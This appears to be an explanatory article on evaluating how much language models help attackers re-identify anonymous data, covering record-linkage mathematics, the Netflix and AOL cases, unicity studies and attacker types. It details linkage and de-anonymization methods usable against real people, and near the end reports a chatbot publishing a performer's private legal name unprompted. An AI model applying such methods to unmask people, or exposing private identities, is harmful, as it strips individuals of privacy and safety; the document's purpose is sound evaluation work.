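# Measuring how much language models help people re-identify anonymous data

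## Re-identification, record linkage and uplift explained

Re-identification means finding out which real person an anonymous or pseudonymous record belongs to. Hospitals, statistics offices and companies remove names from data before they share it, so that researchers can study illness or shopping habits without learning who the people are. People who post online under a username also withhold their names. In both cases, the remaining information is often enough to identify someone when it is compared with a second source.

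Take an invented example. A clinic publishes a table of visits without names. One row describes a woman born on 14 March 1961 who lives in postcode 00017 and takes medication for epilepsy. The town sells its voter list, and three voters on it have that birth date:

| Name on the voter list | Birth date | Sex | Postcode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth Calloway | 14 March 1961 | F | 00017 |
| Dana Price | 14 March 1961 | F | 00020 |
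| Peter Lunt | 14 March 1961 | M | 00017 |

Only Ruth Calloway matches the clinic's row on all three details. Someone with both files can now link her name to her epilepsy, although neither file lists them together.

Birth date, sex and postcode are quasi-identifiers here, details that do not name a person but help single one out when combined. The voter list is the auxiliary data, the outside information an attacker links to the anonymous data. The people on the list are the candidate pool, the group in which the attacker looks for a match. Record linkage is deciding that the clinic's row and the voter entry describe the same woman. Linkage is common and mostly harmless (hospitals use it to merge duplicate files), but it becomes re-identification when one record carries a name and the other was supposed to have had its name removed.

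Evaluators need ways to count the mistakes attackers make. Latanya Sweeney, a computer scientist who did much of the early work in this field, tried with her team to name volunteers in the Personal Genome Project, whose participants share their DNA data. About 579 of the profiles gave a ZIP code (the US postcode), birth date and gender, and the team put names to 241 of them, according to *Reidentifying Anonymous Data* (Schneier, 2013). The project checked those names against its own database, which served as the ground truth (the known correct answers), and confirmed 97% of them. This is the attack's precision, the share of its identifications that are correct. Recall is the share of matchable people whom the attacker correctly identifies. Here it was roughly 234 out of 579, or 40%, and somewhat higher if some of the 579 appeared in no public list. The team offered no name for the other 338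 profiles. Evaluators call this abstention, which means declining to name a match when the evidence is too weak.

Even a simple count like this depends on the scoring rule. The figure is 97% when nicknames and variants of first names count as correct, while *How unique am I?*, a page from Sweeney's own Data Privacy Lab, gives a range of 84 to 97%.

There is also a trade-off between precision and recall. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that an attacker names someone for every one of 1,000 records and gets 400 right. Precision and recall are both 40%, and a victim could plausibly deny any given match. If the attacker instead names someone only for the 200 records with the strongest evidence and gets 190 right, recall falls to 19% but precision rises to 95%, which is much more useful to a blackmailer. For this reason, evaluators often report recall at fixed precision, which is the recall an attacker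 reaches when withholding enough of the weaker guesses to keep precision at a set level, such as 90% or 99%.

### From census tables to search logs

ZIP code, sex and full date of birth can together single out one person, mostly because there are more possible combinations than people. In Cambridge, Massachusetts, two sexes, five ZIP codes and 365 birthdays over 100 years make 365,000 combinations, while the city's voter list held 54,805 people. Sweeney (2000), in *Simple Demographics Often Identify People Uniquely*, used summary tables from the 1990 census to estimate that the combination was likely to be unique for 87% of Americans, or 216 million out of 248 million. The share fell to 53% with town in place of ZIP code, and to 18% with county.

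The famous 87% figure is probably too high. Golle (2006), in *Revisiting the Uniqueness of Simple Demographics in the US Population*, repeated the estimate and got 61% for 1990 and 63% for 2000. His method assumes that births fall evenly across the year. If *n* people in a ZIP code share a sex and a year of birth, the chance that a given one of them shares a birthday with no one else in the group is (364/365)^(*n*−1). That chance is 95% in a group of 20 and about a third in a group of 400. Combining the results for all such groups gives the national share. Golle could not explain why his figure differed from Sweeney's, because he lacked details of her method. He suspected the difference came from the 1990 tables, which gave ages within ZIP codes only from a sample and in five-year bands. His figure is safer to quote because he set out his data and formula so that others could check them.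 He also found that replacing the full birth date with the year alone cuts the unique share from 63% to 0.2%.

Sweeney had already used such a combination to identify a particular person. The Massachusetts agency that bought health insurance for state employees had a file covering about 135,000 employees and their relatives. It believed the file was anonymous, so it gave a copy to researchers and sold one to industry. Sweeney bought the Cambridge voter list for twenty dollars and looked for William Weld, the state's governor. Sweeney (2002) recounts in *k-Anonymity* that six people on the list had Weld's birth date, three of them were men, and only Weld, among those three, lived in his ZIP code. As a remedy, the paper proposes *k*-anonymity, a rule that every combination of quasi-identifiers in a released table must occur at least *k* times, so that a link always leads to several records.

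The Weld match was less certain than usually claimed. Barth-Jones (2012), in *The "Re-identification" of Governor William Weld's Medical Information*, pointed out that the voter list covered only about 55% of the city's residents, so the hospital record could have belonged to an unlisted man with Weld's birthday. The 2000 census counted 174 men aged 50 in that ZIP code, and the birthday formula gives a 62% chance that Weld was the only one of them born on his day. That figure is arguably too low, since the voter list had already ruled out the other registered men. Barth-Jones estimates that about 35% of the city's adults were unregistered. If the same share applies to the 174, about 61 men remained in doubt and the chance rises to about 85% (a rough recalculation, not his figure). Either way, an attacker could not have been sure from the list alone.

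According to Barth-Jones, publicity confirmed which record was Weld's. Weld had collapsed at a graduation ceremony in May 1996, and the press had reported the hospital, the tests, the discharge the next day and the diagnosis of influenza. Anyone could check those facts against the file, even without a voter list. Few people's hospital stays make the news, so re-identifying a governor is weak evidence that an attacker could re-identify other people.

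Search logs have no column for birth date, so identifying someone from them takes more reading than the clinic table or the insurance file did. In the summer of 2006, the internet company AOL posted three months of its users' searches for academic researchers to study, with a number in place of each username. The World Privacy Forum's *FTC Complaint About Search AOL Data Releases* (2006) lists 21,011,340 queries from 657,426 accounts. *A Face Is Exposed for AOL Searcher No. 4417749* (Barbaro and Zeller, 2006) describes how two reporters identified one of the users. She had searched for landscapers in Lilburn, Georgia, for homes sold in a particular subdivision, and for several people with the surname Arnold. These searches led the reporters to Thelma Arnold, a 62-year-old widow in Lilburn, who recognised her searches when a reporter read some of them to her. At the time, AOL's spokesman knew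 of no other user who had been identified from the logs, though several bloggers claimed to have identified others. Researchers later used an algorithm to match film ratings released by Netflix to public reviews, whereas the two reporters identified Arnold by reading her searches and drawing conclusions from them.

### Guessed attributes and memorized text

Arnold's log also contained searches for hand tremors, dry mouth and bipolar disorder. She looked up medical conditions for worried friends, so a stranger who concluded from the log that she was ill would have been wrong, even though the reporters had identified her correctly.

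Attribute inference means concluding from a person's data that they have some property, such as an illness, a job or a home city. It can harm people, but it differs from re-identification. If a language model infers from a pseudonymous account that the writer is a nurse in Leeds, it has not identified the writer, since thousands of people fit that description. The inference may still help someone trying to identify the writer, because the guessed job and city can serve as quasi-identifiers and narrow the candidate pool. An evaluator who scores correct guesses of job and city should report them as attribute inference, and count a re-identification only when the model identifies the right person.

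Language models can also reproduce passages from their training text. If a user asks for a named person's address and the model prints one it memorized, this leaks private information but involves no anonymous record and no linkage. Parametric recall is closer to re-identification. The model identifies the subject of an anonymous record from what it learned in training, without searching. For example, given an unnamed politician's career history, a model may name the politician. This is a genuine identification, but like Sweeney's success with Weld, it depends on how much has already been written about the target, so a test full of famous people will overstate the danger to everyone else.

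### Practical obscurity

Most people have never had their anonymity tested, because testing it would take someone an afternoon or a week. Lawyers use the term practical obscurity for the protection people have when finding and combining facts about them takes too much work, even if each fact is public. The U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *U. S. Dept. of Justice v. Reporters Committee* (1989) made the phrase prominent. A CBS journalist and a press association had asked the FBI for its summary of one man's criminal history. They argued that arrests and convictions are public events, so releasing the summary would take away almost none of his privacy. The Court ruled against them because it saw a vast difference between records that a diligent search of courthouses and police stations might turn up and "a computerized summary located in a single clearinghouse of information."

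Practical obscurity depends on how much work it takes to identify someone, so it can disappear without anyone publishing new facts. Part of Barth-Jones's argument relies on this obscurity. He thought it hard to imagine a lone intruder tracking down every man of Weld's age in the ZIP code to verify their birth dates, and in 1997 he was surely right. The AOL reporters likewise followed one trail in detail out of more than 650,000. Language models matter here because they can read and compare text with little human effort. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026) reports that they can already link pseudonymous accounts to identities at scale, and better than classical methods can.

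### Capability and uplift

AI developers and government institutes test new models for dangerous capabilities, which are abilities that could cause serious harm if misused. The standard examples are helping with biological weapons and cyberattacks, but they could test for re-identification too. A capability test shows what a model can do under test conditions, but not how much worse off the public is because the model exists, since an attacker may have had other ways to do the same thing.

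That difference is called uplift. In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) define harmful capability uplift as the extra harm a person can do with an advanced model, compared with what ordinary tools already allow. They express it as a ratio, *U* = HAI/H, where HAI is the performance of people working with the model and H is the performance of people using only search engines and other common tools. A ratio of 1 means the model added nothing. If people could not do the task without the model, H is zero and the ratio becomes infinite, which Vaccaro and colleagues treat as a flag for the closest scrutiny.

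Others use "uplift" differently. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) found that the research institute RAND counts any gain in human performance from access to AI, that the UK's AI Safety Institute applied the term to bad actors carrying out harmful tasks, and that OpenAI, which rarely used the term, meant the improvement of one model version over another. A new version can improve greatly on the old one and still provide no uplift in Vaccaro's sense. For re-identification, the useful meaning is how much a model increases an attacker's success, or reduces the cost or skill required, compared with what the attacker could do without it.

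The clinic example shows how a model's score differs from its uplift. Any current model would match Ruth Calloway's record to the voter list, but someone with a spreadsheet could do the same. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a model correctly links 90 of 100 such records and a simple matching program links 88. The model's score is high, but its *U* is only about 1.02. On rambling forum posts, the same model might identify 30 authors in 100 where a person with a search engine identifies two. Its score is then a third as high, but its *U* is 15.

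Experience in another field suggests that the comparison group matters. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), volunteers without AI mostly managed to complete the laboratory protocol. If the researchers had tested only people with AI, they could easily have credited the model with successes that didn't require it.

A linkage test can overstate how much a model would help a real attacker, even when the model outperforms the alternatives, because some test conditions raise the score without making re-identification easier in practice. The evaluator usually provides the auxiliary data, which a real attacker would have to find, and may limit the candidates to a few hundred people when a real attacker would have to search a whole city. The model's training data may also contain the answers.

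The ratio has to be reported with the two success rates because it doesn't show how many people an attack exposes. An attack that improves from identifying one person in 1,000 to five in 1,000 has a *U* of 5, while one that improves from 50% to 95% has a *U* of only 1.9 but exposes far more people. The ratio can also miss reductions in the time and skill needed, which are the kind of uplift that practical obscurity would lead one to expect. If a skilled investigator takes a week to identify the same people that a novice with a model identifies in an hour, the ratio of their success rates is 1.

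## Linking records without a language model

To measure what a language model adds, an evaluator needs a classical baseline, meaning the best linkage method that uses no language model, run on the same data. Such methods are old and work very well on tidy data. *(Almost) All of Entity Resolution* (Binette and Steorts, 2020) describes the first computer program for the job, which Howard Newcombe and his colleagues published in 1959. Its task was to match 34,138 birth records from British Columbia with the right ones among 114,471 marriage records. The two files shared no identifying number, only family names, initials, birthplaces and some ages, and none of these was fully reliable. Running at ten records a minute, the program found about 98.3% of the true matches (its recall), and about 99.3% of the links it made were correct (its precision). If success means recall, no language model could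 reach a *U* above 1.02 on those files, because the program missed only about 1.7% of the matches.

### Cleaning, blocking and comparing

Linkage has five stages: cleaning, blocking, comparing fields, scoring and deciding. Cleaning often determines the result. *Probabilistic record linkage* (Sayers, Ben-Shlomo and colleagues, 2015) gives an example in which two four-row files are joined on first and last name. Every row has a match in the other file, but an exact join finds only one of the four pairs because of differences such as stray capitals, a missing hyphen, a nickname and "Steel" for "Steele". A careful linker therefore puts all names in one case, strips punctuation and titles, replaces nicknames with full names, writes every date the same way and looks for placeholder dates such as 1 January 1900.

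Blocking means comparing only plausible pairs. Two files of 10,000 people produce 100 million possible pairs. If the people are spread evenly over ten regions and the linker compares records only within a region, 10 million remain, but the linker will miss anyone who moved to another region between the two files. Newcombe blocked on Soundex, a code that gives similar-sounding surnames the same value, so "Ayad" on a marriage record and "Ayot" on a birth record both became A300. Linkers often make several passes with different blocking keys, so that one pass can catch pairs that another missed. If blocking still separates 5% of the true pairs, recall cannot exceed 95%, however good the later stages are. A poor blocking step in the baseline will therefore make a language model look better than it is.

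Next the linker compares the remaining pairs field by field, recording either a plain yes or no or a degree of similarity. One common measure is edit distance, the number of single-character changes that turn one string into the other. "Steele" and "Steel" differ by one change in six characters, which gives a similarity of 1 − 1/6, or about 0.83. Binette and Steorts illustrate the need for degrees of similarity with a list of people killed in El Salvador's civil war, which a United Nations commission compiled from testimony. One entry reads "Julian Andres Ramos Rojas" and another "Jiliam Rmaos", with the same date of death and the same municipality. The entries probably refer to one man whose name a scanner garbled, although they could refer to a father and son.

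Many organisations use only fixed rules, such as linking two hospital records when birth date, sex and postcode all agree. *Challenges in administrative data linkage for research* explains that such rules usually make few false links, because strangers seldom agree on everything, but miss many true ones, because a single typing error blocks a match. Binette and Steorts cite a series of comparisons in which probabilistic methods did better than fixed rules. An exact join is therefore too weak to be the classical baseline, unless the data are so clean that nothing better is needed.

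### The Fellegi-Sunter model

In 1969 the statisticians Ivan Fellegi and Alan Sunter turned Newcombe's procedure into a theory, which is still the standard way to score a pair of records. Write *γ* for the pattern of agreements and disagreements between two records, for example "surname agrees, postcode does not". The model needs two probabilities:

*m*(*γ*) = the probability of seeing *γ* when the records describe the same person

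*u*(*γ*) = the probability of seeing *γ* when they describe different people

Bayes' theorem then gives the odds that the pair is a match:

odds after comparing = odds before comparing × *m*(*γ*)/*u*(*γ*)

If the fields are independent of each other, the ratio is a product of one factor per field. A field that agrees contributes *m*/*u*, and a field that disagrees contributes (1 − *m*)/(1 − *u*). Taking base-2 logarithms turns the product into a sum of match weights, one per field. A field that agrees has a weight of log2(*m*/*u*), and each extra unit of weight doubles the odds.

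For a single field, *m* mostly measures data quality. It falls below 1 because people mistype, move house and change their names. The value of *u* is the chance that the records of two different people agree on the field, which is about a half for sex and tiny for a postcode. Linkers can also give each value of a field its own *u*, so that agreement on the first name Xander counts for more than agreement on John.

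Suppose a hospital wants to find one patient who appears exactly once in a register of 10,000 people.

| Field | *m* | *u* | *m*/*u* | Weight if it agrees | Weight if it disagrees |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surname | 0.95 | 0.01 | 95 | +6.57 | −4.31 |
| Birth year | 0.98 | 0.0125 | 78.4 | +6.29 | −5.63 |
| Sex | 0.99 | 0.5 | 1.98 | +0.99 | −5.64 |
| Postcode | 0.90 | 0.001 | 900 | +9.81 | −3.32 |

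Before any comparison, the odds that a given entry is the patient are 1 to 9,999, a weight of −13.29. If all four fields agree, their weights add up to 23.66. Adding the starting weight of −13.29 gives 10.37, which means odds of about 1,327 to 1 and a match probability of 99.9%.

If the postcode disagrees and the rest agree, the weights add up to 10.53, the total is −2.76, and the probability falls to about 13%. Among 9,999 strangers, about 0.62 are expected to share the patient's surname, birth year and sex but live elsewhere. The patient's own entry has a 9% chance of showing this pattern, since it requires a wrong or outdated postcode and no other error. The linker should therefore expect 0.09 real matches for every 0.62 coincidences, so the probability of a real match is 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.62), or about 13%.

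That figure treats the pair in isolation, as the model does. If the patient is certainly in the register and such an entry matches only by coincidence, the patient's real entry is elsewhere in the register and usually agrees on all four fields. A linker who finds that no other entry agrees on more than one of surname, birth year and postcode can therefore be much more confident in the match. With these numbers, the probability rises to roughly 95%. If the patient might be missing from the register, the lack of another close match is weaker evidence.

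The odds of a correct match also fall as the register grows. With a million people instead of 10,000, full agreement on the same four fields gives odds of only 13 to 1, or a probability of 93%.

Fellegi and Sunter allowed the linker to link a pair of records, not link it, or send it to a person for clerical review. The linker chooses how often the procedure may link records of two different people and how often it may miss a true match. These limits determine an upper and a lower cut-off on the weight, and pairs between the cut-offs go to review. Fellegi and Sunter proved that no other rule with the same error limits sends fewer pairs to review.

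People often choose the cut-offs by eye. In *Probabilistic linking to enhance deterministic algorithms and reduce linkage errors*, researchers linking English hospital records looked at a histogram of weights, tried cut-offs of 10, 20 and 30, read through the kinds of pairs each one let in, and settled on 21.5. Their *m* for postcode was just 0.68, but because *u* was 0.00001, agreement on postcode still added 16 to a pair's weight. Agreement on the full date of birth added about 12.6. Neither reached the cut-off alone, but the two together did. Reading borderline pairs is the slow part of the work and the part most like what a language model does. An evaluation should therefore record how much of this clerical review the baseline received, since a baseline with none represents an attacker who never looks at the results.

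**Estimating *m* and *u*.** The true values are rarely known, so some linkers estimate *m* by counting how often the other fields agree in pairs of records already linked by a reliable ID number. If birth years disagree in 5% of those pairs, the estimate of *m* for birth year is 0.95. *u* is easier to estimate because almost all possible pairs are non-matches, so the rate of agreement across all pairs approximates it.

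When no such subset exists, linkers use the expectation-maximization algorithm, which William Winkler and Matthew Jaro independently brought to record linkage in the late 1980s. It starts from the fact that the pairs are a mixture of matches and non-matches:

*P*(*γ*) = *q* × *m*(*γ*) + (1 − *q*) × *u*(*γ*)

where *q* is the share of pairs that match. The linker begins with rough guesses for *q*, *m* and *u* and uses them to calculate a match probability *g* for every pair. The next step revises the guesses. The new *m* for surname is the sum of *g* over the pairs whose surnames agree, divided by the sum of *g* over all pairs. The new *u* comes from the same calculation with 1 − *g* in place of *g*, and the new *q* is the average of *g*. These values give new match probabilities, and the two steps alternate until the numbers settle. An attacker can therefore fit the model to the very files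 under attack without knowing a single true identity.

### When the fields are not independent

The model multiplies the fields' ratios together. This is correct only if, among matches and among non-matches, agreement on one field does not make agreement on another more likely. Sayers and colleagues point out that postcode and street name break this condition, since records with the same postcode tend to have the same street name.

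The error can be large. For example, suppose the register has an entry for a neighbour who shares the patient's birth year, sex and postcode but has a different surname. With the weights above, the entry's match probability is about 41%. Adding street name as a fifth field, with the same *m* and *u* as postcode, provides almost no new evidence, because two people in one postcode nearly always share a street name. But when the street names agree, the model multiplies the odds by 900 again, which raises the neighbour's match probability to 99.8%.

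Linkers assume independence because a model without that assumption has too many unknowns. Four yes-or-no fields can produce 16 patterns, whose frequencies supply 15 independent numbers. A model that gives every pattern its own *m* and *u* has 31 unknowns, while one that assumes independence has nine. *Probabilistic Record Linkage and Deduplication after Indexing, Blocking, and Filtering* (2016) notes that the full model usually cannot be estimated for this reason, and suggests a compromise: log-linear models that allow for dependence between selected fields only.

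How much this matters depends on the data. Binette and Steorts describe a 2019 comparison in which modelling the dependence improved accuracy when the fields were poor at telling people apart, but made little difference when they were good. This should worry an evaluator somewhat, since re-identification often has to rely on weak fields because the publisher has removed names and identity numbers.

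The model also scores each pair separately, so it can link one record to several people (*Analysis of Linked Files*, 2024). Jaro faced this problem when he matched a 1985 test census of Tampa, Florida, to a follow-up survey. He solved it by choosing the set of one-to-one links with the highest total weight before applying the cut-off.

### The Netflix Prize attack

Fellegi-Sunter linkage suits files with a few columns that are filled in for nearly everyone. Records of what people watch, buy or visit instead have thousands of columns, one for each film, product or place, and nearly all are blank for any given person.

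In October 2006 the film rental company Netflix offered a million dollars for a better recommendation algorithm and published 100,480,507 ratings by 480,189 of its subscribers, about an eighth of the total. The data included the dates of the ratings but not the subscribers' names. *Robust De-anonymization of Large Datasets* (Narayanan and Shmatikov, 2008) showed that a stranger who knew a few of a subscriber's ratings and their dates could reliably find that subscriber's record. Netflix had said on its website that even subscribers who knew all their own ratings and dates probably couldn't reliably find themselves in the data.

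The attacker starts with a few films the target rated, roughly what rating the target gave each one, and roughly when. The algorithm scores every record in the dataset by adding up how well the record fits each known film. The fit has one part for the rating and one for the date. Each part shrinks as the record's value moves away from the attacker's, on a scale of 1.5 stars for ratings and 30 days for dates.

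Rare films count for more, for the same reason that a match on Xander counts for more than a match on John. Each film's contribution is multiplied by 1/log(*n*), where *n* is the number of subscribers who rated it, so a film with 100 ratings has 2.5 times the weight of one with 100,000. This weighting is a heuristic, and it favors rare films less than the Fellegi-Sunter weight, log2(1/*u*), which would make the rarer film count more than five times as much.

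Because the score is a sum, the attack can still work when some of the attacker's information is wrong. If the attacker wrongly believes the target saw some film, the true record's score loses only that film's contribution. Narayanan and Shmatikov also analysed a stricter version that scores each record by its worst-fitting attribute. This version is easier to reason about mathematically, but one wrong film would rule out the right person.

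The last step determines whether the algorithm reports a match. The algorithm divides the gap between the best and second-best scores by the standard deviation of all the scores, and Narayanan and Shmatikov call the result the eccentricity. If it is below 1.5, the algorithm reports no match. For example, if the standard deviation is 0.5 and the top two scores are 6.0 and 5.8, the eccentricity is 0.4 and the algorithm reports no match. If the second-best score is 4.0 instead, the eccentricity is 4 and the algorithm reports the top-scoring record. Seven in eight Netflix customers were not in the dataset, so without this rule the algorithm would often report somebody else's record. To test the rule, Narayanan and Shmatikov ran the attack on a record, deleted the record and ran the attack again. The algorithm usually found the record the first time and usually reported no match the second time.

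The attack singled out 99% of subscribers using eight ratings, two of them possibly wrong, and dates that could be off by 14 days. Two ratings with dates accurate to three days were enough to single out 68%. Without any dates, an attacker who had ratings for eight films outside the 500 most popular, six of them correct, could single out 84%.

A short calculation shows why a few known attributes can be enough to identify someone's record. A record is a false match if it differs from the target's on more than a share *δ* of the target's attributes. The chance that a false match agrees with the target's record on all of *k* randomly chosen attributes is less than (1 − *δ*)^*k*, so among *N* records the expected number that do is below *N*(1 − *δ*)^*k*. If *δ* is one half, each extra known attribute halves this bound, so an attacker searching twice as many records needs only one more attribute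 to keep the bound the same. The Netflix records were even easier to identify, because most subscribers had no one else with a similar record.

These success rates come from simulated knowledge: Narayanan and Shmatikov took films from the target's own record and added noise. A real attacker has to find the films somewhere, and they tried this only on a few dozen users of the Internet Movie Database (IMDb), where people review films in public. Two of those users matched Netflix records with eccentricities of about 28 and 15, while nearly all the others scored 2 or below. From one of the two records, the researchers could guess at the person's politics and religion. They had no way to confirm either match, and they said the test did not show what share of IMDb users an attacker could identify. Their algorithm is a strong one for the baseline, and researchers have since had language-model agents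 repeat the attack, but Narayanan and Shmatikov did not measure how often it succeeds when the attacker has to collect the auxiliary data.

### *k*-anonymity and unicity

Sweeney's *k*-anonymity was a defence against linkage on a few columns. Publishers achieve it by generalizing or suppressing values until each row matches at least *k* − 1 others on those columns. In the clinic's table of visits, 14 March 1961 might become 1961, and postcode 00017 might become 000**. With *k* = 5, an attacker who knows only the quasi-identifiers has at most a one-in-five chance of picking the right row.

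*k*-anonymity has two well-known gaps. First, it does not prevent attribute inference. If all five matching rows list epilepsy medication, the attacker learns the woman's condition without knowing which row is hers. Second, the publisher has to decide in advance which columns an attacker might know. This can't be done for film ratings, as Narayanan and Shmatikov argue, because any film can help identify someone the attacker has heard discussing it. Making people's entire viewing histories agree in groups of five would leave the data useless.

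For records of this kind, researchers instead measure unicity, the share of people singled out by a few random points from their own record. A person is singled out if no one else's record contains all of those points. The best-known result is from *Unique in the Crowd* (de Montjoye, Hidalgo and colleagues, 2013), which used fifteen months of phone location data on 1.5 million people, accurate to the hour and the nearest antenna. Four place-and-time points singled out 95% of them. Making the data coarser helped little. Uniqueness fell only as the 1/10 power of the resolution, so data ten times coarser would still leave about four-fifths of the uniqueness.

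The 95% figure applies to that dataset, and others give lower figures. In *Re-Identification Risk versus Data Utility for Aggregated Mobility Research*, four points singled out nearly 75% of phone users in Shenzhen, and adding more points raised the share to only about 80%. Only 37% of users there called frequently, compared with 80% in an American dataset, and people who seldom call leave fewer points to match. Unicity also falls as the population grows, but slowly. *The risk of re-identification remains high even in country-scale location datasets* reports estimates from 63 variants of a statistical model, and even the lowest estimate for 20 million people was 43.1%.

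### From uniqueness to identification

A published dataset usually covers only part of the population, so a person who is unique in the file may share the same details with someone outside it. In the same way, someone missing from the voter list could have shared Weld's details. Companies and statisticians have therefore argued that a match never proves whose record it is, and that everyone in a partial dataset keeps plausible deniability.

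In *Estimating the success of re-identifications in incomplete datasets using generative models*, Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye (2019) estimated how likely a match is to be correct. Their model learns from the partial dataset how common each value is and how the attributes are related, and uses this to estimate the probability *p* that a random person has a given combination. In a population of *n* people, the chance that someone with this combination is the only one is (1 − *p*)^(*n*−1). The chance that a match is correct is higher, at (1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*)/(*np*), because an attacker who guesses between two people with the same combination is right half the time.

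For Governor Weld, their model gives a 58% chance that he was unique on ZIP code, birth date and sex, close to the 62% from the birthday formula. The chance that Sweeney's match was correct is 77%. If the file had also listed his number of children, five, that chance would have been 99.8%. The model's most quoted result is that 15 demographic attributes would correctly identify 99.98% of Americans, an estimate based on modelling the population of Massachusetts.

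Rocher and colleagues tested the method by training it on 1% samples of larger populations whose complete data they had. Of the records that the model rated at least 95% likely to be unique, on average about 6.7% were not unique in the full population. So releasing only a sample of a dataset does not by itself protect the people in it, and an attacker can estimate which matches to trust.

An attacker who finds a unique record still needs a second source that links the same attributes to a name, so uniqueness in a dataset is not the same as successful re-identification. Few people could find 15 correct demographic facts about a stranger, and no public directory lists where everyone's phone was at a given time. Unicity studies take the known points from the target's own record, so the auxiliary data is always available and correct. A high uniqueness figure therefore shows that the data would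 not stop an attacker who already knew enough, but it doesn't measure how many attackers know that much. *Measuring re-identification risk using a synthetic estimator to enable data sharing* tries to address part of this problem by estimating the success rate of a specific attack, in which someone takes a record from the dataset and looks for the matching person in the population.

An attacker's success also depends on how many people they must search. Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye (2025), in *A scaling law to model the effectiveness of identification techniques*, fitted a two-parameter curve to 476 sets of results, covering demographic tables, shopping and phone records, and machine-learning systems that recognise faces or writing. The curve predicts how the share of people correctly identified falls as the candidate pool grows. A method that is right 99% of the time among 100 people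 and 80% among 1,000 should be right only about 21% of the time among 10,000. Their forecasts for pools ten times larger than those they had fitted were typically off by about five percentage points.

Some methods lose accuracy much more slowly than in this example. In *Expanding the attack surface*, the accuracy of a machine-learning attack without a language model fell only gradually as the number of people in location and shopping data grew. Rocher and colleagues note that methods using location traces or images have worked in large populations, while those using writing style have not. A language model and a baseline with the same score in a pool of 100 people could therefore have very different scores in a pool of 100,000.

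### Attacks on real data

Demonstrated attacks are much rarer than uniqueness estimates. El Emam, Jonker and colleagues (2011), in *A Systematic Review of Re-Identification Attacks on Health Data*, screened about 1,500 articles from before November 2010 and found fourteen attacks that had re-identified people. Six involved health data. Researchers carried out eleven of the fourteen, usually to show that a risk existed.

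On average the attacks re-identified 26% of records, and 34% in the health datasets. These averages mean little because the 95% confidence intervals are wide (5% to 48% overall and 0 to 74% for health data) and the calculation mixes attackers with quite different aims. Sweeney was looking for one governor and found him, but her attack counts in the review as one success in 135,000 records. Other teams tried to identify everyone in a file of a few hundred people. El Emam and colleagues also calculated that 23 unpublished attacks with a 10% success rate would be enough to lower the overall average significantly, and they thought there could plausibly be that many. Failed attacks are less interesting to publish, and successful ones may also stay secret if the attacker has something to hide.

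Their more useful finding is that in twelve of the fourteen cases the publisher had not followed any recognised standard for protecting the data. Only one attack on health data targeted data that met such a standard, the Safe Harbor rule in US health privacy law, which requires the removal of 18 kinds of detail, including full dates and all but the first three digits of the ZIP code. That attack correctly identified two people out of 15,000, or 0.013%. The low figure fits Golle's finding that very few Americans remain unique once the year replaces the full birth date. However, it comes from a single study, which cannot show how well the rule would protect against an attacker with better auxiliary data.

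The review also has a conflict of interest that was not fully disclosed until more than three years later. In *Correction*, El Emam, Jonker and colleagues (2015) added that El Emam had founded Privacy Analytics, a company that de-identifies data. The conflict doesn't change the counts, which anyone can check against the fourteen publications, but it is a reason to read the reassuring parts with some care.

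The 2019 paper by Rocher and colleagues lists several later attacks. In one, journalists identified German politicians in the browsing histories of three million people. In another, researchers re-identified records six weeks after the Australian government released medical data on a tenth of the population. The paper also lists studies of taxi, bicycle and credit card records, which mainly showed that people were unique in the data. Nobody seems to have replaced the 26% with a better average. *Proposal of a procedure to stratify the reidentification risk of medical data*, from April 2026, draws on a literature search up to November 2024 and favors verified attacks, but its aim was to collect risk factors.

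*What is the patient re-identification risk from using de-identified clinical free text* cited the 0.013% figure as recently as February 2025, to support letting approved researchers work with patient notes inside secure systems where they cannot bring in a second dataset to link. The paper reports finding no published method of re-identifying people under such controls. It also notes that none of the six health attacks in El Emam's review involved clinical text.

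## Choosing the attacker, the comparison and the outcome to measure

A test of a language model can lump together attackers with different aims, as the average in El Emam's review did. Before running a test, an evaluator has to decide who the attacker is, what that attacker would use if the model did not exist, and which change in the results would count as uplift.

### The attacker

The table sketches four attackers who differ enough to need separate tests. Its entries are rough judgements, not measurements.

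| Attacker | Skill | Budget | Data to link with | Tolerance for wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stalker with one target | Can use a chatbot and a search engine | Little money, weeks of free time | Personal knowledge of the target | High, if the stalker can check each guess |
| Fraudster or data broker with thousands of targets | Can write scripts | No more than a match is worth | Marketing files, leaked databases | High for a fraudster, lower for a broker |
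| State security service | Employs engineers or contractors | Large | Phone records, civil registries | Varies, but it can check guesses against closed files |
| Analyst who links people by accident | Good with data | None for this purpose | Whatever the job provides, plus a model that can search the web | None, since any identification is a failure |

A stalker needs to succeed only once, and often starts from a name. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* considers an attacker who knows who the victim is and wants to find their pseudonymous account. This attacker has to match the named person to one account in a candidate pool of thousands. A stalker may also know where the victim works, whom they see and how they talk, but a test that uses only public profiles leaves out this knowledge. Average recall over strangers could therefore understate the danger to someone whose attacker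 is a former partner.

Fraudsters care more about price than accuracy. A scam message to the wrong person costs almost nothing, so they can use guesses that a blackmailer would discard. A data broker needs to keep its customers, but they may never discover its mistakes. Daniel Paleka, one of the researchers who ran the large-scale experiments, expects insurers and background-check companies to be very interested in the technology (CyberScoop, *LLMs are getting better at unmasking people online*). If a background-check company attributed a stranger's forum posts to a job applicant, the applicant might be rejected without learning why.

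The best-documented attackers are states. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that the company found among users of its model, Claude. In Mali, a lone consultant used Claude to build a surveillance platform for the state intelligence service. The platform covers about 25 million SIM cards and matches people against the national biometric registry. In Iran, a provincial unit used Claude to write tools that identify the people behind messenger accounts and phone numbers. Claude contributed mainly software in both cases. The Malian platform runs on local models, so banning the consultant's account did not shut it down.

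For a state attacker, the evaluator should also measure how long an engineer takes to build a working linkage system with and without the model. A test that gives a model two files and counts its matches would not measure this kind of help. Anthropic's investigators judged uplift by speed, scale and depth, but they were looking back at real operations and had no comparison group working without Claude.

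Re-identification can also happen when nobody intends it. In February 2026, xAI's chatbot Grok reportedly published an adult performer's legal name and birth date although nobody had asked for them (AI Incident Database, *Incident 1443*). The performer said she had worked to keep both private, and accounts impersonating her reportedly appeared afterwards. CyberScoop mentions an address instead of a birth date. Neither source explains whether Grok linked her stage name to other records, recalled her legal name from training or copied it from a web page. The incident is evidence of harm, but we can't tell from it how much easier Grok made the identification.

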